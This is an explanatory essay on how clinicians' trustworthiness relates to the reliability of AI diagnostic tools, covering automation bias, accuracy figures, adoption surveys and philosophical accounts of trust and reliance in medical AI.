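# Trust in clinicians and the reliability of AI diagnostic tools

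## Two questions behind one diagnosis

A diagnostic AI tool is software that detects, grades or names a disease from patient data. Some of these tools act alone, some assist a clinician and some write text. When a clinician uses one to reach a diagnosis, colleagues and patients have to judge both whether the clinician deserves their trust and whether the tool is accurate enough to rely on for that patient. People easily confuse these questions because the clinician's judgment and the tool's output usually reach them in one report with one signature.

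Take a physician whose patient, aged 61, has had a cough for two months. He orders a chest X-ray. A radiologist reads it with a detection tool, which draws a box around anything that resembles a lung nodule (a small round spot, usually harmless and sometimes an early cancer). On this film the tool draws no box. The radiologist writes that she sees no nodule, and signs. The physician now has to send the patient home or order a CT scan, and all he has to go on is three lines of text with a name underneath. He could ask four questions about them:

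- Is the radiologist competent and honest?
- Is the tool accurate?
- Did the radiologist check the tool's output independently?
- If the report is wrong, does anyone answer for it, and who?

The answer to one of these questions tells us little about the others. Suppose the radiologist is excellent, but the hospital has bought a tool that does badly on films from the hospital's older machines. The physician is right to trust her, even though she would be wrong to rely on the tool. The patient may come to no harm if the radiologist reads the film herself and finds the nodule that the software missed.

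Now suppose she has very good software, and at six in the evening she still has forty films to read. She glances at the screen, sees that the software has marked nothing, and signs the report. She is as competent as she was that morning and the tool is accurate, but nobody has checked this film. It is fair to ask whether she is still entirely honest, since her signature implies that she read it, though she would reply that she did look. Her habit is hard to spot because most evenings the report will be correct anyway. A person can also check without being competent. A trainee in his first week of nights may go over every corner of the film and not recognise what is in front of him.

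Answerability is also separate from the rest. A hospital can have a clear policy that the signing radiologist answers for every report, and insurance to back it, yet still run a poor tool that no one checks. A patient who is diagnosed late as a result knows whom to sue. Conversely, a good radiologist can carefully check a good tool and both can miss a nodule behind the heart, after which the radiologist, the hospital and the software company each say one of the others is responsible.

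Clinicians make some of these distinctions themselves. *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* (Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou, 2024) reports interviews with eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about software, then still in development, that would assess the baby's heart rate during labour. Accuracy mattered most to them, but many also held that final responsibility should stay with them however good the software became. One obstetrician pointed out that in court "you can't say, 'Oh the computer told me it's okay.'" Interviews with thirteen people about a tool they had never used cannot show how clinicians behave, but they do show that clinicians can care a great deal about accuracy and still treat responsibility as a separate question.

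### Reliance, trust and checking

Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform as needed. The physician relies on the radiologist when he sends the patient home, and the radiologist relies on the tool when she skips a second look because it drew no box. Both rely on the X-ray machine.

Interpersonal trust means relying on a person and also counting on their goodwill or commitment, so their failure can be a betrayal. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) argues that a colleague who lets us down has betrayed us, whereas a bridge that collapses has only failed. "Betrayed" is a little strong for ordinary mistakes. The physician will be sorry to learn that the radiologist read the film carefully and missed the nodule, but he will feel wronged if he learns that she never opened it. Philosophers disagree about whether any attitude of this kind can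 properly extend to software.

Epistemic trust is narrower. It means trust in someone or something only as a source of information. The physician can have it in a radiologist he dislikes and wouldn't trust in other matters. Because epistemic trust doesn't require goodwill from the source, writers can apply the concept to software without first deciding whether software could have goodwill.

Reliability is how consistently a tool gives correct results under stated conditions, as shown by tests. The conditions matter because a tool may be reliable on X-rays of patients who can stand and hold their breath, but much less reliable on bedside X-rays of very sick patients. People also rely on unreliable tools and ignore reliable ones. Over-reliance means following a tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

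Checking means that a clinician personally examines the evidence for a tool's output before acting on it. The radiologist does this by studying the film as well as the boxes. In concurrent reading, she sees the tool's output at the same time as the film, so it may influence her judgment. In sequential reading, she forms her own judgment before seeing the output, so she has an opinion that the tool cannot have influenced.

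She also needs something to check the tool's output against. Hanhart and Zohar discuss an ethnographic study in which Lebovitz and colleagues watched radiologists use AI tools in three departments of a teaching hospital. The radiologists worked through their disagreements with the tool in only one department, where they were reading chest CT and could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier scans. A single hand X-ray gave radiologists almost nothing to test the output against, and those in the other two departments either accepted the output without scrutiny or dismissed it. The physician's patient had a chest X-ray, which is probably closer to the hand X-ray than to the CT in how much it gives her to check.

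Monitoring is continuing oversight, by clinicians, hospitals or regulators, of the conditions that keep a tool reliable. No one can do it from one patient's film. For example, a hospital might count the cancers its tool misses each quarter, and count again after buying new X-ray machines or installing an update. If a hospital does none of this, even a careful radiologist there will not know whether the tool is getting worse.

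Hospitals and vendors often offer a "human in the loop" as the safeguard. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a background report for a meeting on the physician's role, warns that the phrase describes a position in the workflow and does not guarantee meaningful oversight. To provide that oversight, clinicians need time, information and the authority to overrule the tool, which they do not consistently have in many current installations.

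### Tools that act alone, assist or write

How much of this a clinician can do depends on what kind of tool it is.

A tool that acts alone returns a conclusion without a clinician's review. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist reading them. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, describes this as the first clearance anywhere for AI that closes a breast screening case. At least one radiologist still reads any examination that the software does not class as clearly normal, and the certificate covers only organised screening, so it excludes women who come in with symptoms. Vara says around 97% of screening mammograms turn out normal, so the number that no radiologist reads could become very large. Constantin also points out that the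 company's headline study tested a different mode of use. When the software clears a woman's mammogram, nobody checks the result, so her safety depends on the tool's accuracy and on whoever monitors it.

In the radiologist's case, the tool assists her. A current example is DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in September 2026. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) lists what the tool helps to detect and locate, including lung nodules, air around a collapsed lung and abnormalities in the space between the lungs. The tool points to a place on the film, and the radiologist decides what is there. If she looks at that place herself, she can disagree with the tool without much difficulty.

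Tools that write text produce some or all of the report. HOPPR Presto went on sale in June 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026), it puts findings from AI models that the practice has selected into a draft, using each radiologist's existing templates. A detection tool that misses a nodule leaves it unmarked, but a drafting tool may also write a fluent sentence stating that the lungs are clear, set out exactly as the radiologist would have written it. Hanhart and Zohar add that text-writing systems can leave out or invent clinically important details, so the radiologist has to compare the draft with the image as well as read it for sense.

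### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Hanhart and Zohar give both figures for IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In 2018 it became the first tool of its kind that the FDA authorised to work without a physician's review. Its sensitivity in the main trial was 87.2%, meaning it caught about 87 of every 100 people with the disease and missed 13. Its specificity was 90.7%, meaning it cleared about 91 of every 100 people without the disease and wrongly flagged 9.

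Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other. These tools typically compute a score for each image and flag every score above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, and a tool that flagged everybody would have a sensitivity of 100% and be useless. A vendor who quotes only one figure therefore tells the buyer very little. To work out the chance that a patient's clear result is correct, called its predictive value, a physician needs to know how common the disease is as well as both figures.

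Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little regard for contrary evidence. Suppose the radiologist notices a faint shadow near the collarbone, sees that the tool has drawn no box around it, and decides that it is only a rib crossing a blood vessel. Without the tool, she would have recommended a CT scan. She looked carefully enough to see the shadow, but the missing box changed how she interpreted it. It is hard to tell automation bias from sensible deference on a single film, because a radiologist should give some weight to the output of a tool that is better than she is at finding nodules. Researchers can distinguish the two only by giving clinicians many cases with known answers, including some where the tool's output is deliberately wrong.

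The bias matters to the physician because it makes the radiologist's check depend on the tool's accuracy, when he was probably counting on two separate protections. Suppose the tool misses 10% of nodules, the radiologist misses 20% when working alone, and their misses are independent. If she reports every nodule that either of them finds, only 2% are missed. If she reports exactly what the tool marks, 10% are missed, the same as with the tool alone. Real radiologists presumably fall somewhere in between, partly because nodules that are hard for software to find are often hard for people too.

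### How many clinicians use these tools

Most physicians in the United States now use AI, but far fewer use it for diagnosis. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026. Of those who answered the question about their practice, 72% used at least one AI application, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure is 81%, but that includes the 9% who were uncertain which AI applications their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%). Only 17% used AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

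The relevant figure for diagnosis is 17%, which probably understates how many physicians AI output reaches, because the question was about tools that physicians bring into their own practice. The physician with the coughing patient could truthfully have answered no and still be acting every week on reports that a colleague wrote with a detection tool.

Radiology is well ahead of medicine as a whole in adopting AI. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* collected responses from the head of every radiology department in the UK, starting in September 2025. AI was in use in 75% of departments, up from 69% a year earlier. 58% of departments used it to help interpret images, 26% to decide which scans to read first and 11% to draft reports. A department counts as using AI even if it has only one tool for one type of scan, so the share of reports that involve AI could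 be much lower. The tools had not saved much labour. Among departments that used AI for interpretation, 15% reported that it had increased their workload and 13% that it had reduced it. One radiologist complained that having to check the output slowed down stroke reporting, adding "I often conclude that it is incorrect".

More products are available than either survey might suggest. By December 2025, the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,300 entries, 1,039 of them in radiology, according to Radiology Business' *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals*. The list counts devices that companies are allowed to sell, many of which may be unused.

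Writers on the subject hold four main views of how trust in the clinician relates to the reliability of the tool. Some argue that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, some that people can trust a tool even though it is not a person, some that measured reliability is enough to justify reliance, and some that AI should work as the clinician's partner. They disagree about whether clinicians notice when the tool is wrong, whether human checking still improves the diagnosis, how colleagues and patients judge clinicians who use AI, and who is responsible when a tool misleads a clinician.

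## The view that AI can be relied on but not trusted

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argued that people can rely on a diagnostic tool, and that the tool can deserve their reliance, but that nobody can trust it. He also predicted that patients' relationships with their doctors would suffer as medicine came to depend on such tools. The claim about tools is much easier to defend than the prediction about patients, so it helps to set out the steps separately:

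1. Trusting someone to do something takes more than relying on them to do it.
2. The extra ingredient is either the right kind of motive or an obligation that the trusted person deserves blame for breaking.
3. Software has no motives, and blaming it makes no sense.
4. So people can rely on software but cannot trust it.
5. As software overtakes clinicians at diagnosis, clinicians will have to defer to it.
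6. Patients will then depend on software where they used to trust a clinician, and the relationship will be poorer.

Someone could accept the account of trust in steps 1 to 4 and still think the predictions in steps 5 and 6 are wrong.

Hatherley supports the first step with two cases. Stan is planning a burglary. For a month he has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday morning and come back at seven, and he is relying on her to do the same next Monday. Brendan has a painful chronic illness, and his GP, Dr Smith, has looked after him for 15 years. When the pain gets worse he makes an appointment, confident that she can help. Both men are relying on someone, and both have good evidence that she will do what they expect. But it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane. If she ruins his plan by staying at home with a cold, he has no complaint against her, whereas Brendan would have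 a complaint if Dr Smith couldn't be bothered to read his notes.

The cases show that trust needs something extra, but they don't show what it is because they differ in several ways. Jane doesn't know that Stan exists, and Stan means her harm.

### Motives and blame

Hatherley draws on other philosophers for possible accounts of what trust requires beyond reliance. On Russell Hardin's "encapsulated interest" account, Brendan trusts Dr Smith if he believes that she takes his interests into account because they are his. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes the definition from Hardin's 2002 book, in which the trusted person has this concern because she values the continuation of the relationship. A GP who simply wanted to keep Brendan on her list would therefore qualify. Hardin still excluded machines, even one designed to serve his interests: "I would not, in our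 usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton".

Annette Baier described trust as reliance on another person's goodwill rather than on their dependable habits. Karen Jones added that the person who trusts expects the other to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on her". A doctor might see a patient at the end of a long day, for example, because she knows he is counting on her. A nodule detector processes every film in the same way, regardless of who the patient is or how frightened they are.

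The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out problems with each of these accounts. Its counterexample to Hardin is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He has an interest in the relationship continuing, and they can rely on him, but they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why. Critics of Baier point out that we trust strangers without assuming that they feel any goodwill towards us, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Jones later abandoned her own goodwill account because she came to think that a narrow definition of goodwill left out too much and a broad one covered any positive motive.

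Medicine has many cases like that of the stranger. The man with the cough has never met the radiologist who read his chest X-ray. She may feel nothing about him in particular and be careful mainly because she is proud of her work or afraid of a complaint. It still seems natural to say that he trusts her.

Another account of trust better fits a clinician who does the right thing out of self-interest. On this view, which Hatherley takes from Philip Nickel and Krist Vaesen, I rely on you when I predict that you will do something and trust you when I judge that you ought to do it. Margaret Urban Walker's similar theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows the trusted person almost any motive, including fear of penalties, as long as she does what she should.

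Hatherley's second reason for holding that AI can't be trusted is that an obligation makes sense only for someone who deserves blame for failing to meet it. If software misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, people will look for someone to blame among the designers, the hospital and the supervising clinician, and it would be misguided to blame the software. He compares trusting AI to trusting the sun to rise. He is supremely confident that it will rise, but he doesn't consider that confidence trust. I think this reason is stronger than the one about motives, because it doesn't depend on the disputed idea that trust requires goodwill.

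The premise that software has no motives is also a little less obvious than it was in 2020. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) contrasts two ways AI researchers now describe their systems. Askell and colleagues discuss Claude, Anthropic's model, much as if it were a person, while Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to have no agency. The paper takes no position on whether an AI system could be a person, but notes that a system without agency could be neither honest nor dishonest. A nodule detector, like Bengio's design, clearly has no agency. A language model that drafts a report and discusses it with the physician is a harder case for Hatherley's claim about motives, though a hospital would still look for a person to hold responsible if the report were wrong.

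### Whether patients would lose trust in their doctors

Hatherley has good reason to worry about a loss of trust, because patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and keep to a treatment. But he concedes that AI would change little if it remained a tool like a stethoscope, because patients would still trust the doctor who interpreted its output. His prediction therefore also depends on the premise that clinicians must defer to a machine that is more accurate than they are.

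When he wrote, there was limited evidence that machines would overtake clinicians. He cites a 2019 review in which deep learning matched clinicians on some diagnostic tasks, but warns that only 14 of the 31,587 articles the review's search returned compared the two on the same test data. The premise is easier to accept in 2026, when a certified product already finalizes the reading of normal mammograms without a radiologist.

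Even if clinicians must defer to AI, Hatherley's conclusion doesn't follow. When a GP accepts a potassium level from the laboratory instead of guessing it herself, her patient still trusts her, not the analyser. He trusts her to order the right test, to notice when a result makes no sense, and to ring him promptly if it is dangerous. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) describes a similar chain for AI, in which physicians judge the output and patients judge whether to trust their physician's reliance on it. A doctor would betray that trust if she knew that nobody had tested the tool on patients like this one and used it anyway because it was quick.

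Hatherley's worry is stronger when the doctor adds nothing to the diagnosis. If she only reads out the software's result, her skill and goodwill don't affect whether the diagnosis is right. They still affect what she tells the patient and what she does next, so the loss of trust would be only partial.

Patients' reports are mixed. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, a qualitative study from 2025, patients' trust in the tools grew out of their trust in health professionals. One man explained his confidence by listing a hernia operation, a knee replacement and a shoulder treatment that had all gone well. People with worse memories of hospitals might answer differently. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, published in August 2026, found that people whose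 AI-generated assessments matched their physician's judgment tended to report more trust in physicians. This is only an association, and trust is easier to maintain when the AI and the physician agree. Disagreements were uncommon, and most people who experienced one asked for clarification or saw another physician.

By contrast, participants in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, a qualitative study from 2025, feared that they wouldn't know whom to trust if the doctor and the AI reached different diagnoses. A few would trust the AI if it worked properly and had learned from representative data. Some trust could therefore shift from doctors to AI, but none of these studies shows the general shift that Hatherley predicted.

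### Mainz's three objections

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, makes three objections to the argument. The first is that Hatherley considers only accounts of trust between persons. There are also accounts of trust between agents, and some agents may be artificial. Mainz gives the example of Mark Coeckelbergh's functional account, on which calling an artificial agent trustworthy means that people believe it will do what they expect and what it is supposed to do.

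This shows that Hatherley's conclusion depends on which account of trust one picks, but Mainz establishes little beyond that. His definition, as stated, would make a bad tool with a good reputation trustworthy. He also acknowledges the objection that a functional account reduces trust to reliability, but takes no position on it. If the objection is right, Hatherley could accept everything Mainz claims for the software and object only to the word "trust".

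Many people do speak of trusting AI. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) reports that international experts agreed on a minimal definition, under which trusting an AI system means giving it discretionary power over a specific healthcare task. They also agreed that trust leaves people vulnerable to betrayal. A hospital can give a nodule detector discretion, but it is hard to see how the detector, rather than the company that sold it, could betray anyone.

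Mainz's second objection is that if trust requires motives, software obviously cannot be trustworthy, and it makes no sense to criticise it for that. He argues that people mostly care whether the output is accurate and the performance consistent, though he adds that they should care about bias too.

This is persuasive as a point about the tool, and Hatherley partly agrees, since he wanted the European Union to rename its "trustworthy AI" programme "reliable AI". But Hatherley was worried about what happens between patients and doctors, which Mainz hardly discusses. Mainz accepts the premise that creates the worry, since he thinks practitioners must follow an algorithm that consistently outperforms them. He would have done better to argue that patients can go on trusting a doctor who follows such an algorithm.

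The third objection is to Hatherley's claim that when a patient trusts a clinician to do something, the clinician normally acquires an obligation to do it, with exceptions for misguided or unwelcome trust. In Mainz's counterexample, Jones is a clinician, Smith is his patient, and both are Jehovah's Witnesses. Smith will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter, which he refuses. He trusts Jones not to mention the option to his wife Clara, an atheist. Jones welcomes the trust and keeps quiet, and Smith dies. Mainz finds it implausible that Jones had a moral obligation to keep the option from Clara, whatever the law of confidentiality required.

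Many doctors would disagree with Mainz about the case, because they regard confidentiality as a moral duty as well as a legal one. They would probably also say that the duty comes from being Smith's doctor and would bind Jones even if Smith didn't trust him. That supports Mainz's general point that trust alone doesn't create obligations. But it does little to weaken Hatherley's view, since he can say that clinicians have obligations because of their role and that software has none. Katherine Hawley's account of trust, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, already allows for this. On her account, to trust someone is to believe that they have a commitment and will meet it, and a commitment can come with a job.

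### Campaigns for public trust

The difference between trust and reliance has practical consequences for governments and companies that want the public to accept medical AI. For several years before 2021, both had worried about a "public trust deficit" and tried to reduce it with ethics codes, advisory boards and publicity. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) consider this approach ineffective at best and possibly dangerous.

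Kerasidou and colleagues argue that campaigning for trust is ineffective because people trust when they have reasons to, and a campaign doesn't supply any. Their main example is care.data, an English scheme to reuse patients' GP records for research and other purposes. In 2013 the public objected to the loss of privacy and to the commercial partners, and the government eventually withdrew the scheme. Policymakers often cite care.data as a warning about losing public trust. Kerasidou and colleagues reply that people had explained what was wrong and nobody took them seriously.

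They also question whether the public was ever hostile to the technology. In a 2017 survey for the Royal Society, participants were highly positive about machine learning in health, and a 2018 report for the Academy of Medical Sciences found similar optimism. People were worried about profiteering, weak regulation and opaque deals between public bodies and companies. A campaign to persuade them that the technology is wonderful does not address these concerns. Voluntary ethics codes do little better. They have barely changed what technology professionals do, and they reassure only people who already expect companies to follow them.

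Trust makes people vulnerable. Patients accept this with doctors, who work under professional duties and can lose their licence. Kerasidou and colleagues argued that AI companies had no comparable history of duties and enforcement, so asking the public to trust them meant asking people to accept a risk that the companies remained free to ignore. They proposed reliance instead, backed by contracts, regulation and penalties. A company that stands to lose money by behaving badly becomes more predictable, whether or not it cares about patients. Trust might follow later, once companies had earned it.

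The case against publicity campaigns is convincing. It is less clear that law can do without trust, because somebody has to enforce it, and regulators see only part of what a company does. A vendor could try its tool on ten collections of films and submit only the best results. Philosophers of science have similarly debated whether incentives can replace good character among researchers. In *Trust in Science*, Rolin reports Karen Frost-Arnold's objection that relying on incentives assumes someone always detects misconduct and punishes it effectively. Rolin also reports John Hardwig's view that better institutions could reduce the need for honest people but never remove it.

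### Trusting the makers and relying on the output

Hanhart and Zohar agree that an algorithm has no commitments and can't be held accountable. They leave open Hatherley's claim that nobody can ever trust one, since they allow a thin sense in which trusting a tool means relying on it with less monitoring. They focus mainly on where trust should go instead. Hatherley had set aside trust in institutions, but they place trust in the developer who chose the training data, the regulator who licensed the tool, the hospital that bought it and whoever monitors it there, all of whom can make and break commitments. In their view, a clinician should only rely on the output for an individual patient, not trust it, and should rely on it only as far as she has validated it.

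Rolin notes that some philosophers would object that we rely even on organisations without trusting them. The practical advice survives that objection. Suppose the radiologist's hospital chose its nodule detector carefully, the regulator cleared it and the trial results were good. She is right to think well of everyone involved, but she still can't infer whether the tool has missed something on the film in front of her. Hanhart and Zohar think the typical error with diagnostic AI is to move, without noticing, from a good opinion of the people and organisations behind a tool to confidence in a particular result.

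An obvious reply is that clinicians have always depended on conclusions they couldn't check. A physician who reads "no nodule" in a radiologist's report has no evidence of his own. In the terms of *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), he has good reasons to believe that the radiologist has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig thought this was enough to make a belief rational, and that people who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would end up with worse beliefs. A patient who doubts his doctor can ask other doctors, but he then depends on their conclusions.

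Experts are in the same position within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig required the chain of dependence to end with someone who has the evidence. When a radiologist reads the film herself, it ends with her. If she skips the film because the AI tool drew no box on it, the chain continues to the people who built and tested the tool, who know how often it is right but have never seen this patient.

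In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) disputes that experts must trust one another to depend on one another. He defines trusting a colleague's report as assuming that she has good reasons for it, and relying on it as assuming only that she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A lost hiker can follow directions from someone who isn't sure of them and ask again when she meets the next person. Similarly, a physician can act on a report without fully trusting the radiologist, if he stays ready to ask again. Software doesn't meet even this weaker standard, because it isn't trying to do anything. Machery was writing about people, so his definition doesn't rule out using the word "reliance" for tools, but it shows how much we normally assume about a colleague's intentions.

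Margaret Bearman and Rola Ajjawi, whom Hanhart and Zohar discuss, take the reply further. They argue that human expertise is as hard to trace as a computer's output, so trying to see inside the black box is misconceived and students should learn to work with opacity. Hanhart and Zohar accept that experts are opaque. An experienced radiologist, for example, may recognise a cancer at a glance and be unable to say how. But they deny that this makes her equivalent to an algorithm, and give three differences.

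**Questioning and accountability.** A physician can call a radiologist, tell her that the patient smoked for forty years, and ask her to look again near the collarbone. Even if she can't explain her first impression, she can reconsider it, argue with the physician, and take responsibility for the answer. With IDx-DR, the autonomous tool for diabetic eye disease, the clinician has a photograph and a result but no way to check the result against the photograph. Overruling such a tool doesn't improve it, because the model stops learning once the regulator has cleared it.

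The contrast between clinicians and AI tools is less sharp for language models, which can answer follow-up questions. These answers may not help much, since an explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its output. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* warns that such explanations can produce misplaced confidence. The difference in accountability is clearer, because a human still has to answer for the model's mistakes.

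A radiologist's misses depend on her own tiredness and blind spots, while a model's tend to fall on whole groups of patients whom its training data underrepresented, at every hospital that uses it. Hanhart and Zohar cite two older studies of systems that don't read images. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in an algorithm that helped manage the care of millions of people. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using, and found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

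The sepsis result is a weaker illustration than they suggest. Missing two thirds of all cases is poor performance overall and tells us little about particular groups, though it does show how far one bad model can spread. Radiologists' errors are not fully independent either, since many of them trained in similar ways and find the same places on a film difficult. A consistent error also has one advantage, because a hospital that finds it can warn everybody at once, whereas nobody can predict which film a tired colleague will misread. But someone has to look for the pattern, because no single clinician will see enough cases to notice it.

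AI diagnostic tools are tested on large groups, but a clinician has to decide about one patient. Hanhart and Zohar imagine a trainee whose patient is 58 and has had type 2 diabetes for 15 years. IDx-DR reports no disease, but the photograph only just meets the quality standard, and the tool's trial deliberately recruited extra patients who were likely to have the disease. The trainee can't tell from the published figures whether this result is right.

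If the tool is as sensitive and specific as it was in that trial, about 1 in 65 clear results will be wrong in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, and about 1 in 18 where 30% have it. A trainee who knows how common the disease is in her clinic can therefore estimate how likely it is that a patient with a clear result has it, though she can't be certain whether he does.

The same limitation applies to people. The physician's confidence in the radiologist also rests on her record with other patients, because he has no separate proof that she is right about this one. But she can add knowledge of the individual case, for example that the patient's old scar explains the shadow, or that the patient moved during the X-ray and she would like another. A tool may give a confidence score, but Hanhart and Zohar warn that a score such as 0.94 can be systematically miscalibrated for a certain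 group of patients or type of camera.

They also mention that clinicians usually consult a colleague when in doubt, whereas an AI tool gives a result for every case before anyone asks. Clinicians therefore have many more opportunities to accept a conclusion without examining it.

Their standard, that a clinician may rely on an output only as far as she has validated it, is demanding. Under it, she has little basis for relying on IDx-DR, which gives her almost nothing to validate, and when no radiologist reads a woman's mammogram, no clinician validates the result. Hanhart and Zohar accept much of this, and want hospitals to ask before buying a tool what a clinician can do when she doubts its output. It would be odd, however, if patients had to forgo a tool because nobody could check each of its answers, even though it made fewer mistakes than the available clinicians.

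## The view that a tool can be trusted without being a person

It is hard to describe how clinicians work with a good tool without using the word "trust". Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a lung specialist called Bob, whose hospital has software that classifies chest X-rays as COVID-19 or not. Bob and his colleagues all follow the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But Bob also rereads the official documentation, interrupts other doctors on their rounds for second opinions, and has persuaded a data engineer to build him an interface that shows the software's retraining schedule. His colleagues get equally good results without any of this. Since they all rely on the software, the obvious way to describe the difference is to say that the others trust it more than Bob does.

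We talk about people in the same way. A surgeon who trusts her trainee lets him close a wound without standing over him. Even Annette Baier, whose goodwill account Hatherley used to argue that nobody can trust AI, wrote in a passage Ferrario quotes that trust "itself involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". If trusting a person partly means that we stop checking up on them, a clinician can trust a machine in that respect without imagining that it wishes her well. Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, adds that people already speak of trusting themselves, animals and institutions, and of infants trusting their parents. No single set of conditions fits all of these, since an infant, for example, has no beliefs about its parents' obligations.

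### Trust as reduced monitoring

The best-known account of this kind comes from Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*. Its first layer is what they call simple trust. A radiologist simply trusts a nodule detector if she is willing to rely on it to mark nodules and doesn't plan to gather or process any further information about whether it can. She may already have spent six months testing it. In a reply to Hatherley that Nickel quotes, they argued that after enough trials a physician knows a tool's error patterns and can rely on it without updating those beliefs each time.

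Simple trust doesn't require any belief about the tool. For example, a tourist follows a stranger's hand gestures to his hotel because he can't speak the language. Reflective trust is the belief that the tool is trustworthy, meaning that it has properties that are objective reasons to rely on it unsupervised. Someone can hold this belief and still be unable to act on it. For example, two colleagues from countries that were once at war may each know from experience that the other is reliable but be unable to stop watching him. Full trust, called "paradigmatic" in the paper, combines the belief with the willingness to stop checking.

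Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, apply the layers to physicians and get four types:

| | Checks the tool little | Checks the tool a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Has good grounds for thinking it trustworthy | Full trust: a trained physician who has learned its error patterns | Reflective trust only: a careful physician who still looks for obvious errors |
| Has no good grounds | Simple or unjustified trust: an enthusiast who likes the interface and has heard colleagues praise it | Little or no trust: a physician who started the job a few days ago |

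On this account, trust is well placed when the tool is trustworthy, the physician has good grounds for believing so, and that belief is the reason she checks it less. An enthusiast without such grounds misplaces his trust even if the tool turns out to be excellent. Ferrario and Loi also exclude a physician who has read about a tool's good test results and would like to check it but isn't free to, because his beliefs aren't the reason he checks it so little.

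How reliable a tool must be before a clinician can stop checking its results depends on what is at stake. Ferrario and colleagues would weigh the chance and benefit of success, the harm of failure, and the time and effort of control. Suppose a detector misses a nodule on 4 films in every 1,000, and a radiologist who rechecked every film would find half of those. At two minutes a film, she would spend about 33 hours finding two nodules. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a late diagnosis would do to those two patients and what else she could do for others in that time. The same error rate in a tool that detects broken toes would hardly justify rechecking every film.

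The definition's main weakness is that it is too broad. Stan, Hatherley's burglar, watched Jane's house for a month and is now willing to rely on her routine without watching, so by this definition he trusts her fully. A radiologist who signs reports after a glance because she has run out of time also has at least simple trust in the software, since the authors list time pressure among the ordinary causes of simple trust. Ferrario's newer version is broader still. It treats trust as a measure of how efficiently someone relies on a thing, so any reliance involves some trust. The authors can't dismiss Stan's case because it concerns people, since they offered the model for both people and machines. They would do better to claim only that reduced monitoring is the part of trust that carries over to machines.

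### Giving a tool discretion

Nickel objects for a different reason. If trusting a tool is only a disposition not to check it, then a clinician whose tool fails has "only herself to blame". He thinks this puts too little blame on the people who sold her the tool.

On Nickel's account, a clinician trusts a tool when she gives it discretionary authority over a medical question, meaning one that no rule laid down in advance can settle. For example, to decide whether a frail patient should get a particular treatment, she used to read the notes and look at the patient. Now she relies largely on a colour-coded risk score. She expects the score to be reasonably good, and she thinks it ought to be, because that is what the software is for. Nickel requires both expectations. On his view, a clinician who uses a tool only because she has no other option doesn't trust it.

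Software can't have obligations, so Nickel holds the people who design and install it responsible to the clinician for making sure it does its job. The clinician trusts them through the software, although she will probably never meet them, much as someone in quarantine comes to trust whoever delivers their parcels. Hanhart and Zohar also direct trust towards the people and organisations behind a tool, but they keep that trust separate from the tool's output. Nickel thinks a vendor who shows a clinician a risk score has invited her to act on it.

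He offers four questions for deciding whether such trust is well placed. What question does the tool answer? Are there good reasons to let it answer that question? Does the clinician have those reasons herself? Is the tool's authority properly limited? A hospital might have excellent reasons for using a nodule detector, such as fewer errors or more consistent reports, but never tell its radiologists. A radiologist's trust in the detector would then fail on the third question. Her trust would also be unsound if managers were secretly using the detector's records to compare radiologists' performance and she would have objected had she known. Trust fails on the fourth question in cases of automation bias, because the clinician accepts the tool's answer even when her own judgment should have made her doubt it.

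The international experts in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* also defined trust as giving discretion, and they agreed that hospitals and regulators should promote trust only where it is warranted. Nickel's questions are a reasonable way to find out whether it is, though answering the second depends mostly on whoever has to judge the evidence.

### Built-in intentions and epistemic trust

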